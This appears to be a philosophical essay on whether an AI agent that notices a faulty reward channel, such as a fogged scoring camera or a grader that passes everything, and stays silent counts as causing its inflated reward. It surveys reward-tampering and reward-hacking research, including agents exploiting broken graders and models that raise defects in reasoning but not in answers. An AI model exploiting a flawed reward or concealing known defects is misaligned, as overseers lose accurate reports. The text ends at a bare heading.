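# Where an AI agent's duty to maintain or report its reward channel could come from

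## Reward channels, omissions and the case of the fogged camera

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, or agent, by reward. The agent does something and receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it does more of whatever brings high numbers. The reward may come from a camera and a program that interprets the pictures, a set of tests that runs on a piece of code, or a person who picks the better of two answers. The agent's reward channel is the whole chain of sensors, code and people that turns what happens into the reward.

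The best-known worry about reward channels is that an agent will break one to collect reward it has not earned. An agent might also find its channel already broken and do nothing, even though it could do something about it. Whether it then helps cause the false reward depends on how one treats inaction. Some theories count a failure to act as a cause only if whoever failed to act was supposed to act. On those theories, the agent does not help cause the false reward unless it had a duty to keep the channel working, or at least to tell someone. It is far from obvious where a machine would get such a duty. Possible sources are the designer's specification, the agent's role, the instructions of the people it works for, and its own earlier risky conduct.

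### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the problem a formal statement that later work has built on. They start from a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, a rule for the probability of each next state, and a function that assigns a reward to each state. This last function they take to be the true reward: what the agent would receive if the channel worked as its designers intended. They then add a corruption function C, which takes the state and the true reward and returns the observed reward, the number the agent actually receives:

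observed reward in state s = C(s, true reward in state s)

Where the channel works, C returns the true reward unchanged. Rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C turns every true reward there into 1. Reward corruption is any difference between observed and true reward, whatever its cause.

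Corruption is worse than noise because the short-circuited sensor errs in the same direction every time, so its errors don't average out over many readings as noise does. The same paper proves a limit on how much an agent can learn about the true reward from such a signal alone.

A fault can open the gap, as in the shower. So can misspecification, where the channel works as built but was designed to measure the wrong thing. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent found that it could score well by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. The agent can also open the gap itself by hijacking the channel and awarding itself the maximum, which is called wireheading. Everitt and colleagues also include a system that infers its goal from watching a human supervisor and misreads what the supervisor does. They represent all of these with the same function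 C, and say that the source of the corruption does not matter for their basic model. That is reasonable because they want to find agents that do well despite bad reward data, but it means that C does not identify who or what is to blame.

In an artificial test world, researchers know both the observed reward and the hidden reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into small grid worlds. In one of these, a garden, the agent should water tomatoes, but a bucket distorts what it sees so that every tomato looks watered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward there and 3.41 in hidden reward, which counts the tomatoes really watered. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), a study of models that inflate their own grades when those grades set their reward, makes the same distinction but uses the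 terms "implemented" and "intended" reward.

### From corruption to tampering

Before 2017 most work on the subject dealt with wireheading, and the 2017 paper widened the focus to bad reward data of every kind. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2019), which shares three authors with the 2017 paper, narrowed it again. It reserves "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence by the agent on the reward process itself. Gaming a badly chosen score does not count, so the racing boat would not be tampering, because it leaves the scoring unchanged.

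An agent can tamper with the program that calculates the reward, the feedback that people use to train that program, or the information the program receives. The paper gives two examples of the third kind. In one, an agent in a grid can add fake diamonds to its own camera image. In the other, a hypothetical self-driving car discovers a bug in its satellite positioning that makes it appear to have arrived when it has not. The car exploits the bug, which it did not create, and stops driving.

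One example in the paper comes close to plain inaction. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also switch the rewards itself by stepping on certain other squares. Everitt and colleagues count the agent as tampering if it either walks around the user or visits those other squares. An agent that only walks around the user has altered nothing, but it has avoided someone who would have corrected a fault that was there from the start.

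Some of the designs they propose against tampering treat the two conditions differently. One agent judges its plans by its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour. It leaves the payment squares alone but still avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. A variant that plans as if no correction could affect its later choices does not avoid the user. It has no incentive to influence the reward function, whether by damaging it or, presumably, by repairing it.

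Usage since then has been loose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward tampering in one place as a close relative of reward hacking. Elsewhere it puts reward tampering in a narrower class, with rewritten tests and camera-angle tricks, in which the system alters the medium through which people oversee it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, through either a flawed reward signal or an environment with too few constraints. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses simulations in which false rewards stand for "reward tampering or sensor malfunctions". In one of them, a four-legged robot earns a bonus when it strikes the ground hard at speed, which imitates a motion sensor driven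 past its limit. The fault is in the sensor, but the robot has to run in a particular way to trigger it.

All these usages involve an agent that does something. Generally, reward tampering is reward corruption attributable to the agent, and attribution is fairly easy when we can point to an act.

### The fogged camera

Suppose a robot cleans the floor of a large hall. A camera at the edge of the hall scores each shift by counting the dirt still visible: the less dirt, the higher the reward. One day the lens fogs up, through no act of the robot. Through the fog the floor looks spotless, and the robot receives 10 for a shift that would have earned 3 with a clear lens. The fault lasts five shifts. Observed reward over that time comes to 50 and true reward to 15, so the fog has inflated the robot's reward by 35. (To fit the 2017 model, divide by ten: in the fogged state, C turns 0.3 into 1.)

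The robot's brushes still register dirt, and they register too much for the floor to be as clean as a score of 10 implies, so the robot can notice the mismatch. It could wipe the lens or send a report to someone responsible, but it carries on as before. If it had sent a report after the first shift, and someone had cleaned the lens before the second, that would have prevented four shifts of false reward at 7 each, or 28 of the 35. Each further shift of delay would have reduced the preventable amount by 7.

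This does not seem to be reward tampering under the 2021 definition. An agent tampers with the input when it changes the relation between the world and the camera image beyond the range the designers intended, and here the fog made the change. The robot's sweeping accounts for 3 of the reward, and the fog adds the other 7. Cleaning the lens would look more like tampering, since designers usually fear a robot reaching for the camera that scores it. Pursuing observed reward would not lead the robot to clean the lens either, because that would cut its reward from 10 to 3 a shift.

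The case has a counterpart in software. A coding agent earns its reward from an automatic grader that runs tests on its code. The agent notices that the grader passes every submission. It could report the defect, but it keeps submitting code.

Broken graders are common enough to matter. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes defects in the test set-up that let a model in training earn full credit without solving the task. An audit in *Avalon-M1* (2026) led to fixes for misgrading or broken tasks in 34 collections of training environments. Causes included swapped arguments and wrong reference answers. The closest match to a grader that passes everything is in *LEGO-RL* (2026), a report on a system for training coding agents. In about 2.5% of the tasks its developers inspected, the grader wrongly applied the reference patch, the correct solution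 that comes with the task. Such a grader would presumably test that solution and pass whatever the agent had submitted.

*LEGO-RL* sorts such failures into two groups. Agent-side failures include actions like editing the test files, which occurred at rates between 2.4% and 19.4% before the developers added defences. Environment-side failures include rewards that have become disconnected from what the agent does, as with the misapplied patch. This division makes sense for engineers deciding what to fix, but an agent that sees the environment's fault and keeps quiet does not fit neatly into either group.

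Agents of that kind exist. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight leading models programming problems whose checkers had known defects. In 44.3% of 1,800 runs, the models voiced some concern about the test set-up in their visible reasoning or code comments, but only 11.8% of the final answers disclosed a concern. These cases differ from the broken grader because most of the checkers rejected valid work, so the fault counted against the model. A fault that increases the agent's reward gives it, if anything, less reason to speak up. The gap between noticing a defect and reporting it is still relevant to the broken grader.

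### Everyone else who did nothing

Others besides the robot also left the lens fogged. A technician crossed the hall after the first shift and did not clean it. The developer, who could see the scores from an office, did not release an update that checks the camera against the brushes. A second robot, working in the next hall, did not come to wipe the lens. A passer-by saw the fog through the open door and did not go in to wipe it off.

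Each of these is an omission in the thin sense of the word: someone or something did not do a thing, whether or not anybody expected it. Behind each stands a would-be preventer, an act that did not happen and that would have prevented the outcome. Suppose that any one of the five could have put the matter right before the second shift. Write 1 for each party that acts in time and 0 for each that does not. Then

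inflation = 35 − 28 × max(robot, technician, developer, second robot, passer-by)

In the actual case, all five values are 0 and the inflation is 35. If any one of them had been 1 and the other four had stayed at 0, the inflation would have been 7. Under a simple test for causation, something is a cause if the outcome would have been different had it been different. By that test, the robot's omission and the passer-by's each made a difference of 28. Swapping the five names around in the formula doesn't change any of the values. There is also no reason to stop at five, since the same holds for every resident of the city who could have walked in with a cloth.

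Hardly anyone would say that the whole city caused the false reward. The selection problem is the difficulty of explaining why only some of the many omissions on which an outcome depends count as its causes. Knowledge, benefit and access to the lens don't solve it here, because none of them cleanly separates the robot from everyone else on the list. The robot knew about the fog, but the passer-by also saw it, and the technician may well have. The robot received the inflated reward, but a developer may also benefit from having high scores to show. The robot was close to the lens and able to reach it, and so was the technician. These are real differences of degree, and some may matter a good deal for blame, but none appears in the formula.

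A duty would distinguish the technician's omission from the passer-by's. If the technician's job includes looking after the lens and the passer-by has no such duty, then a theory on which an omission is a cause only if the omitter was supposed to act will count the technician's omission as a cause, but not the passer-by's. Whether the robot's omission counts depends on whether the robot was supposed to do something about the lens, and on what could have given it that duty.

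## How a duty can turn an omission into a cause

Some accounts hold that an omission can be a cause because something was supposed to happen and didn't. The leading one began as a chapter of McGrath's (2002) doctoral thesis, *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*. McGrath starts with an example in which Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dries up and dies. Most people would say that Barry's not watering the plant caused its death. Carlos didn't water it either, but he lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice or her plant, and most people would deny that his omission was a cause.

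Yet if Carlos had watered the plant, it would have lived, just as it would have if Barry had. Barry made a promise and Carlos didn't, but it is hard to see how a promise could affect causation, which philosophers usually regard as a natural relation with no values in it. If the promise is irrelevant, the two omissions have the same causal status. McGrath calls the result a dilemma: either no omission is ever a cause, or far more omissions are causes than common sense allows. Bernstein's survey *The Metaphysics of Omissions* illustrates the same problem with the Queen of England, who also failed to water the plant. In the hall with the fogged camera, the passer-by is in Carlos's position and the technician is in Barry's, assuming the technician's job includes looking after the lens.

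Some philosophers accept that no omission is a cause. They may hold that only events can be causes and an omission is not an event, or that a cause must pass something physical, such as energy, to its effect. A robot that doesn't wipe a lens passes nothing to it. Others accept that omissions are causes everywhere, because they think an omission is a cause whenever the omitted act would have changed the outcome. McGrath thinks both sides need to explain why ordinary judgment goes wrong, and that neither has a good explanation. So she assumes for the sake of argument that ordinary judgment is right and looks for the rule behind it.

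### Four analyses that fail

The simplest candidate is counterfactual dependence, the test that gave the same result for the robot's omission and the passer-by's. Carlos is the counterexample to the claim that dependence is sufficient. McGrath also asks whether it is necessary. Suppose that Bertha hates the plant and would have doused it with acid if Barry had watered it. The plant would have died either way, yet Barry's omission still seems to have caused its actual death. One could reply that death by acid would have been a different death. McGrath leaves this unsettled and asks only which would-be preventers matter.

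One possible test for whose omission caused the plant's death is to imagine the smallest change to the actual world that would have saved the plant, and see who waters it. This test excludes Carlos, because a great deal would have to change before he turned up with a watering can. But it also excludes Larry, whose omission was a cause. Larry promises to water plants and then doesn't, because he enjoys seeing them die, so his watering this one was a remote possibility. If anyone had saved it, it would have been Andrew, a neighbour who nearly walked past the window and would have broken in to water it.

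The analysis also fails in the other direction, by counting omissions as causes when they don't seem to be. Suppose Alice goes on holiday and forgets to call Andrew, who would certainly have come. The closest way for the plant to survive is that she calls and he waters it. Yet Alice's failure to arrange anything seems to be a cause, while Andrew's not watering the plant doesn't, since nobody asked him. Bernstein has defended a related view, on which omissions count as causes when the omitted acts are close enough to actuality, and the Larry case is a problem for it too. In the hall, suppose the passer-by had a handkerchief out when the phone rang, while the technician had resolved never to touch the lens again. Judged by closeness, the passer-by's omission would be a cause and the technician's would not.

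Larry ought to have watered the plant and Andrew had no obligation to, so McGrath next tries a moral analysis, on which an omission is a cause of an event if the agent morally ought to have prevented the event. This is too narrow. The failure of Kathy's alarm clock to ring causes her to arrive late, but a clock has no moral obligations. A hit man's failure to shoot Mr Big is a cause of Mr Big's boarding his plane, but the hit man had no moral duty to shoot. On this analysis, the technician's omission might count as a cause, but the robot's would count only if machines can have moral duties.

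McGrath rejects the last candidate, which replaces morality with reasonable expectation, because reasonable expectations vary with the evidence available at a time, whereas the causal facts do not. On this view, an omission is a cause when it was reasonable to expect the act, as we expect alarm clocks to ring and people to keep promises. Suppose Larry leaves misleading evidence that innocent Iris will water the plant. It becomes reasonable to expect Iris to do it, but her omission does not cause the plant's death. Anyone who knows Larry's record has no reason to expect him to water it, yet his omission is still a cause. Similarly, if someone in the hall had circulated a forged memo saying that the second robot would clean all the lenses, people there could reasonably have expected it to come, but the memo would not have made the robot's absence a cause of the false reward.

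### What would normally have prevented it

McGrath concludes that our judgments about omissions depend on what ought to happen, in a sense that is broader than morality and does not depend on anyone's evidence. She calls this the normal, and it is normal for a thing to do what it is supposed to do. People are supposed to keep promises, alarm clocks to ring at the set time, hearts to pump blood, and the rain to come in April. The standards can come from morality, the practice of promising, the design of artefacts, biology, or the laws of nature. What is normal need not be usual. Even an unreliable alarm clock is supposed to ring on time, and tadpoles are supposed to grow into frogs, though predators usually eat them first.

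An omitted act is a normal would-be preventer of an event if, supposing that something had prevented the event, it would have been normal by some standard actually in force for that act to have done so. Barry's promise creates such a standard for Barry. Nothing creates one for Carlos. McGrath's proposal is then:

An omission *o* causes an event *e* if and only if *o* and *e* both occur and either

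- the omitted act is a normal would-be preventer of *e*, or
- there is another event *e\** that causes *e*, and the omitted act is a normal would-be preventer of *e\**.

The second condition covers indirect effects. Suppose that a bug feeds on Alice's plant and dies when the plant does. Barry's promise makes watering the normal way to save the plant, though not the bug. Since the plant's death causes the bug's, Barry's failure to water causes both. The condition matters for reward channels because false reward has effects of its own. If the robot is still learning, five shifts of top scores may teach it to skip the corners. Wiping the lens is the technician's normal way to prevent false scores, though not dirty corners. Since the false scores cause the dirty corners, the technician's omission causes them too. The proposal can't define causation in other terms, because it uses the words "cause"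 and "prevent" itself, but McGrath only wants it to separate omissions that are causes from those that aren't.

One standard is enough to make an omission a cause, even if the omitted act is abnormal by other standards. Larry's breaking his word is normal by the standard of his own habits, but he was supposed to water the plant by the standard of promising, and that makes his omission a cause. The hall might have one rule that cleaning robots must keep away from cameras and another that they must report faults. Wiping the lens would then be abnormal by the first rule, while a report would be a normal would-be preventer by the second. Not wiping and not reporting are separate omissions, so the second can be a cause even if the first isn't.

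Artefact standards allow an omission to be a cause even where nobody has a moral duty. Suppose the camera has a small heater that should switch on when moisture gathers on the lens, but it stays off. On McGrath's account, the heater's failure to switch on is a cause of the false reward, just as the alarm clock's failure to ring is a cause of Kathy's lateness, though neither device is to blame. If the robot has a fault-reporting routine that should have run and didn't, its failure to report the fault could be a cause in the same way, whether or not an AI agent can have a duty in any fuller sense.

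The developer's position resembles Alice's. McGrath says that houseplants, like carpets and bicycles, come with standards of care, and that this makes Alice's failure to arrange for watering a cause even though it wasn't morally wrong. If cameras that score robots also come with standards of care, the developer's failure to provide a check on the camera is a cause. The omissions of the second robot and the passer-by don't seem to be causes, since no standard calls for either of them to look after this lens.

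Passers-by avoid being causes only as long as they have no relevant habits. McGrath describes Alan, an environmentalist who hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant. When he forgets and the plant dies, his omission is a cause because his regular visits have set a standard. On her view, even an accidental regularity can set one. A passer-by who had wiped the lens every Friday for a year, for no particular reason, would therefore be one of the causes on the Friday they stayed away. "Supposed to" in McGrath's sense is thus considerably weaker than "had a duty to". I think this is a real problem if we want to use causation by omission to identify who is to blame.

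McGrath considers the objection that causation is part of nature and cannot depend on norms. She replies that many of the standards in her account don't depend on people. The April rain would be late by its own standard even if nobody were there to notice, and it was a Darwinian discovery that a peacock's tail is supposed to attract a mate. This reply is less helpful for cameras, because their standards do come from people, so a line in a maintenance contract could settle whether someone's inaction caused a false score. McGrath accepts that on her account causal facts may depend on something as remote as an old promise made miles away. She adds that even if she is wrong about causation itself, her proposal still describes when people are prepared to say that an omission caused something.

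### Causes not worth mentioning, and explanations that are not causes

Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, accepts that a great many omissions are causes. If the plant would have lived had Carlos watered it, then Carlos's not watering it is one of the causes of its death. We rarely say so because, he writes, there are "ever so many reasons why it might be inappropriate to say something ...". It may be irrelevant, for instance, or suggest something false. On this view, all five omissions in the hall caused the false reward, and so did those of everyone else in the city. The technician's duty affects only which causes we mention. An engineer who asks why the scores are wrong wants to hear about the technician, and mentioning the passer-by would wrongly suggest that somebody had been relying on them.

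McGrath objects that this explains silence better than it explains denial. If asked about Carlos, Alice would say that he did not cause the death, rather than just change the subject. People do sometimes say things they know are false because it is helpful. Someone looking for dinner with hungry philosophers might say that there are no Indian restaurants nearby when the only one refuses to serve philosophers. But Alice believes what she says about Carlos.

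People may deny that Caesar's birth caused his death until someone takes them through the chain of events between the two. But when people deny that Carlos caused the plant's death by not watering it, pointing out that watering would have saved it tends to make them doubt that dependence is enough for causation. This seems to me a good objection to Lewis's explanation of why people supposedly make this mistake, though they could still be mistaken for some other reason. If Lewis is right, the robot's inaction was a cause of the false reward with or without a duty, and a duty could affect only blame.

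Beebee (2004), in *Causing and Nothingness*, denies that omissions are causes. She holds that causation is always a relation between events, and that when something fails to happen there is no event to be related. She admits that this conflicts with many common beliefs, such as the belief that Jones's failure to close the fire doors was a cause of the fire. In her defence, she argues that people also deny that many absences are causes, and that these denials are hard to accommodate in a theory that counts omissions as causes. Neither side therefore has much of an advantage in matching common sense.

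According to Beebee, omissions can explain events but don't cause them. McGrath, working from an earlier manuscript, describes the idea this way: when we mention an omission in an explanation, we say something negative about the event's causal history. If we say "The robot sent no report", we mean that no report from the robot interrupted the false scores. On this view, the causes were the fog and whatever else was happening in the camera, and people call the omission a cause because they don't distinguish causing from explaining.

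McGrath replies that Carlos's omission passes the same test, since it is also a negative truth about how the plant died that he didn't water it. If people confuse explanations with causes, and his omission explains the death, they should call it a cause, but they don't. Beebee could restrict which omissions count as explanations, but the obvious restriction is to those that broke some standard, which raises the selection problem again. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* goes further and rejects a range of arguments for views like Beebee's, including the argument that they require fewer things to exist.

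### What people count as a cause

McGrath relied on her own sense of what people would say, which Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016) tested in *Cause by Omission and Norm*. In their first experiment, 58 people read about an invented game called Bash Ball. Zach fails to tell his teammate Harmon where an opposing player is, and that player knocks Harmon out of the game. Half of the participants read that the rules allowed Zach to talk to Harmon, in which case he could be expected to warn him. The other half read that the rules forbade it. In both versions, the outcome depended on Zach's silence in the same way. When Zach was allowed to speak, 21 of 29 participants (72%) said that his not telling Harmon caused Harmon to get out, compared with 7 of 29 (24%) when he was not.

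The second experiment is closer to the fogged camera case. A machine broke down because nobody had put oil in it. Janet was responsible for the oil, and Kate either was her backup or had no responsibility for it. When Kate was the backup, 92% of 37 participants said that her not putting oil in caused the breakdown, compared with 21% of 28 when she had no responsibility. In the same two conditions, 95% and 96% respectively said this of Janet, so making Kate responsible too made almost no difference to how people judged Janet. If people think about the hall in the same way, a technician's lapse would not excuse a robot that was supposed to act as backup.

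Survey answers can reflect what participants think the experimenter wants, but people have little reason to try to please the experimenter when they are only trying to recall a word. Henne and colleagues therefore ran a memory test with 136 people, who read that Kate's not putting oil into the machine "allowed" it to break down and later had to fill in the missing verb. When Kate was the backup, 71% wrongly remembered a form of "cause", compared with 48% when she was not. This gap is smaller than in the direct questions.

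Henne and colleagues also tested Beebee's claim that people who call omissions causes are confused. They asked some of 148 economics students whether Kate's omission caused the breakdown, and others whether the machine broke down because of it. All took a short test of reflectiveness, which measures how well people resist tempting wrong answers. The researchers reasoned that if Beebee is right, more reflective students should be less likely to call omissions causes. They found no such effect, but acknowledge that a negative result can't settle the matter. The average ratings for "caused" and "because" were almost identical, at 10.73 and 10.63 on a 14-point scale. I think people who confuse the two ideas would also give similar ratings, so the experiment is weaker evidence against Beebee than Henne and colleagues suggest.

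Henne and colleagues take McGrath to predict that people will call an omission a cause when it breaks a norm and deny that it is one when it doesn't. Vaassen (2022), in *Absence and Abnormality*, shows that "only abnormal omissions are causes" is a different claim from McGrath's proposal, and uses revolvers to argue that both are false. In a single-action revolver, cocking the hammer puts it under spring pressure, and a part called the sear holds it back. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way, and the gun fires. The sear's not blocking the hammer seems to be a cause of the shot, yet nothing abnormal has happened, since the sear is supposed to move when someone pulls the trigger. McGrath's proposal can count this omission as a cause, because if something had kept the cocked gun from firing, the sear's holding the hammer would have been a normal way for that to happen. In a double-action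 revolver, one pull of the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases it. There the sear could stop the shot only by malfunctioning, so it is not a normal would-be preventer, but its getting out of the way still seems to be a cause.

These cases make it risky to argue that the robot had no duty and therefore did not cause the false reward. But they don't show that the robot's inaction was a cause even without a duty. Pulling the trigger fires the gun by releasing the sear, whereas the fog did not produce false scores by stopping the robot from wiping the lens. If a vandal had fogged the lens and also disabled the robot's reporting, the missing report would be much more like the missing sear.

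Henne (2019), one of the original experimenters, has since raised a different doubt. In *Omissions, Causation, and Modality*, he suggests that norms matter because they affect which alternatives seem relevant, and that their influence may fade once people see those alternatives. He showed 852 people pictures of a machine with a wire, a battery and a speaker. A safety switch determined whether the wire was supposed to touch the battery. In the basic picture, the wire doesn't touch the battery and the speaker plays music. Participants chose whether the wire's not touching the battery "causes" or "allows" the music. Those who saw only this picture chose "causes" more often when the wire was supposed to touch the battery. Among those who also saw the machine in two other states, including one where the wire doesn't touch the battery and no music plays, the norm had no detectable effect. In a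 follow-up with 557 people, Henne stated explicitly what the machine could not do. The norm again had no detectable effect, but the possibilities people were shown did change their answers.

This is a reason to be careful about treating norms as part of causation itself. But it doesn't solve the selection problem, because participants judged a single wire and never had to choose between rival omissions.

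### Ranking situations by how normal they are

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, build norms into the formal models that computer scientists use to represent causes. A causal model consists of variables and equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others. For a cut-down version of the hall, let F be 1 if the lens fogs. Let T, R and P be 1 if the technician, the robot or the passer-by, respectively, acts in time to get the lens clean before the second shift. Let I be 1 if inflated scores continue after the first shift. Then

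I = F × (1 − T) × (1 − R) × (1 − P)

In the actual case F is 1, the three acts are 0, and I is 1. Halpern and Hitchcock call any assignment of values to the variables a world. They start from an earlier definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl, under which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, with certain other variables held fixed where necessary. A world in which such a change occurs is a witness. The world in which the technician cleans the lens and the inflation stops is a witness for the technician's omission. The robot's omission, the passer-by's omission and the fog have equally good witnesses, so all four are causes under the earlier definition.

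The revised definition ranks worlds from more to less normal and counts a witness only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. A world where the lens is clear is more normal than one where it is fogged, so the fog is a cause. A world where the technician does the job is more normal than one where the technician neglects it, so the technician's omission is also a cause. But a world where a stranger comes in to service the equipment is less normal than one where the stranger walks past, so the stranger's omission is not a cause.

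Halpern and Hitchcock can represent each of the main positions on omissions by changing the ranking. In their own example, a neighbour fails to water flowers in hot weather. The positions give the following results in the hall example.

| What the ranking treats as normal | Fog | Technician | Robot | Passer-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not acting is always more normal than acting | Cause | No | No | No |
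| Acting is as normal as not acting, but a clear lens is much more normal than either | Chief cause | Lesser cause | Lesser cause | Lesser cause |
| Acting is as normal as not acting, and a clear lens is no more normal than either | Cause | Equal cause | Equal cause | Equal cause |
| Each party's doing what it is supposed to do is more normal | Cause | Cause | Only if it was supposed to act | No |

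The first row is Beebee's position. Philosophers such as Phil Dowe and Ned Hall hold the second, which gives omissions a secondary kind of causal status. The third is Lewis's and the last is McGrath's. Halpern and Hitchcock don't choose between these positions, but they point out that the first requires a clear line between acts and omissions, which can't always be drawn. For example, if an action hero survives poison gas by holding her breath, it is unclear whether she did something or merely didn't breathe.

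A witness only has to be at least as normal as the actual world, so a tie is enough. Someone who thinks reporting the fog would be just as normal as staying silent must therefore count the robot's silence as a cause, even though it broke no rule. The ranking may instead leave the two worlds incomparable. Then neither is at least as normal as the other, and the silence is not a cause. So when nobody has said what the robot should do, the verdict depends on whether we treat the two worlds as equally normal or as incomparable.

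The ranking also allows for degrees of causation. Halpern and Hitchcock expect people to be more willing to call something a cause the more normal its best witness is compared with those of its rivals. They cite an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her with none to write down an important message. Only assistants had permission to take pens. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same claim about the assistant. When both had permission, the ratings were closer together. The oil experiment fits the comparison with rivals less well, because Janet's figure barely fell when Kate was also at fault. However, Janet's figures were above 94% in both versions, which left little room to see a change.

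Halpern and Hitchcock also discuss a neighbour who agreed to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. They suspect people would blame the neighbour as much as ever but see the omission as less of a cause, and would hold the homeowner partly responsible for choosing such a person. On McGrath's account, bad habits make no difference to whether Larry's omission is a cause. The equivalent in the hall is a robot that is supposed to report faults but never has. If Halpern and Hitchcock are right, the developer who kept relying on it would bear some of the causal responsibility.

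Halpern and Hitchcock consider the objection that all this makes causation subjective. They reply that the equations are objective, and that norms affect only our judgment, after the fact, of which particular things caused an outcome. For Lewis, by contrast, every cause is objectively a cause, and norms affect only which ones we pick out. On either view, the definition takes the ranking of what is more normal as given. Halpern and Hitchcock compare this to the position of a lawyer who argues that a defendant did or did not cause some harm and has to defend her assumptions about what was normal. Likewise, anyone who ranks a hall where the robot reports the fog above one where it keeps sweeping has to defend that ranking before deciding what caused the false reward.

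## What it means to say an AI agent was supposed to act

"The robot ought to have reported the fogged lens" can mean that the robot malfunctioned, that it broke a rule of some practice it takes part in, that it breached a legal duty, or that it did something morally wrong. The robot would have to meet very different conditions for each of these claims to be true. Under most theories that tie causation to what an agent was supposed to do, only one of them has to be true.

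### Four readings of "ought"

Suppose the makers gave the robot a routine that sends a message whenever readings from its brushes and the camera conflict, and the routine doesn't run. The robot has then malfunctioned by an artefact standard, meaning it hasn't done what a made thing is supposed to do given its design. The robot doesn't need a mind to fail in this way, and a smoke alarm can fail in the same way. But if nobody built the robot to report faults, it doesn't malfunction by not reporting them.

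Practices such as chess or shift work have rules that anyone taking part can break. A chess program that moves its king into check has made an illegal move, whether or not it understands chess. It only has to be a player, meaning that its opponent and the arbiter treat its outputs as moves. Likewise, a rule that whoever works a shift must report faults covers the robot only if people in the hall treat it as working the shift, rather than as equipment that somebody else uses. A robot can break such a rule without malfunctioning. If a vendor builds a robot to hide faults so that its scores look good, the robot is working as designed when it doesn't report the fog, but it still breaks the hall's rule.

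A robot can breach a legal duty only if a law in force places that duty on the robot itself. However capable it is, it can't breach a law that applies only to its owner.

Moral wrongdoing has the most demanding conditions. Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, describes the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. On their account, people are responsible for an act or omission only if the process that produced it responds to reasons. They must recognise reasons to behave differently, including moral ones, across an understandable range of situations, and must act on those reasons in at least one of them. The process must also be their own, which largely means they accept that others may properly hold them responsible for its results. If a robot reported fog when a hospital relied on its scores to control infection, but ignored fog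 when nobody used the scores, that would be some evidence that it responds to moral reasons. It is harder to say what would show that a robot accepts being held responsible.

For McGrath, any standard actually in force is enough, so any of the four readings would make the robot's silence a cause of the false reward. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of situations can also draw on any of the four, provided that whoever makes the ranking can defend it. Only the purely moral analysis, which McGrath rejected, requires the robot to have done something morally wrong.

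So the robot's omission can be a cause even if the robot isn't a moral agent. But the camera's heater is a cause in the same way when it fails to switch on, and we wouldn't call that reward tampering. If tampering means corruption that we attribute to the agent in some stronger sense, a malfunction alone isn't enough to show that the robot tampered.

### Whether only moral agents can have duties

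One might object that it makes no sense to speak of a machine's duties at all. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anything that has a duty is answerable for breaching it.
2. Only something that can recognise moral reasons and act on them is answerable for what it does.
3. AI agents cannot recognise moral reasons or act on them.
4. Therefore AI agents have no duties, and an agent that fails to report a fault breaches none.

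Someone can have a duty without being answerable for breaching it, contrary to premise 1. The King of England may be immune from prosecution, yet lawyers can still sensibly ask whether he acted unlawfully. A defender of the premise could reply that they are only asking what would follow if he weren't immune, or that he remains morally answerable. The premise is most plausible for moral duties. But if "duty" means only moral duty, the argument doesn't affect artefact standards or the rules of practices, which are enough for McGrath's account.

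Premise 2, that answerability requires moral understanding, seems too strong for law, because a thoroughly amoral person has the same legal duties as everyone else. In *Law-Following AI*, a law-review article on designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a weaker condition. If an entity's behaviour responds to legal reasoning, the law can require it to reason about the law and comply. This explains why animals have no legal duties. A chimpanzee can act, but it cannot consult a statute and change its plans in response. Current language models can do something like this, at least some of the time.

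The legal version of premise 3, the claim about what AI agents lack, is that most legal duties involve a mental state such as knowledge or intent, and that machines have no mental states. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that many of the mental states that matter in law are plausibly functional. An intention, for instance, arguably consists largely of a disposition to act in ways that further some end, and developers try to train such dispositions into their systems. Whether the system has subjective experience is a separate question. They add that courts can't look into human minds either, and have to infer what people knew from outside evidence. One rule they suggest is that an AI system "knows" whatever information it received while running, which would mean that the robot knew what its brushes registered.

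An agent's written reasoning could also be evidence of what it knew. The models in Gomez's experiment raised concerns about the test set-up far more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so it would be hard to argue that they were unaware of them. However, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that it is unclear how accurately such reasoning reflects what produced the behaviour, so a lack of incriminating text doesn't prove innocence.

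They also suggest that the law could drop the mental element for AI agents, so that a court would consider only whether the agent did the forbidden thing, such as making a false statement to obtain someone's property. This works less well for a duty to report. A court can identify a false statement without knowing whether the speaker knew it was false, but a robot that noticed the fog and stayed silent looks the same as one that never noticed it. A court that ignored what the robot could have noticed would have to treat both silences as breaches. Their other suggestion fits better. A court could ask what a reasonable person with the agent's information and cognitive abilities would have expected to happen.

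The argument therefore shows at most that AI agents have no moral duties, and only if they can't respond to moral reasons. It doesn't rule out legal duties, though somebody would have to enact them.

### Legal duties without legal personhood

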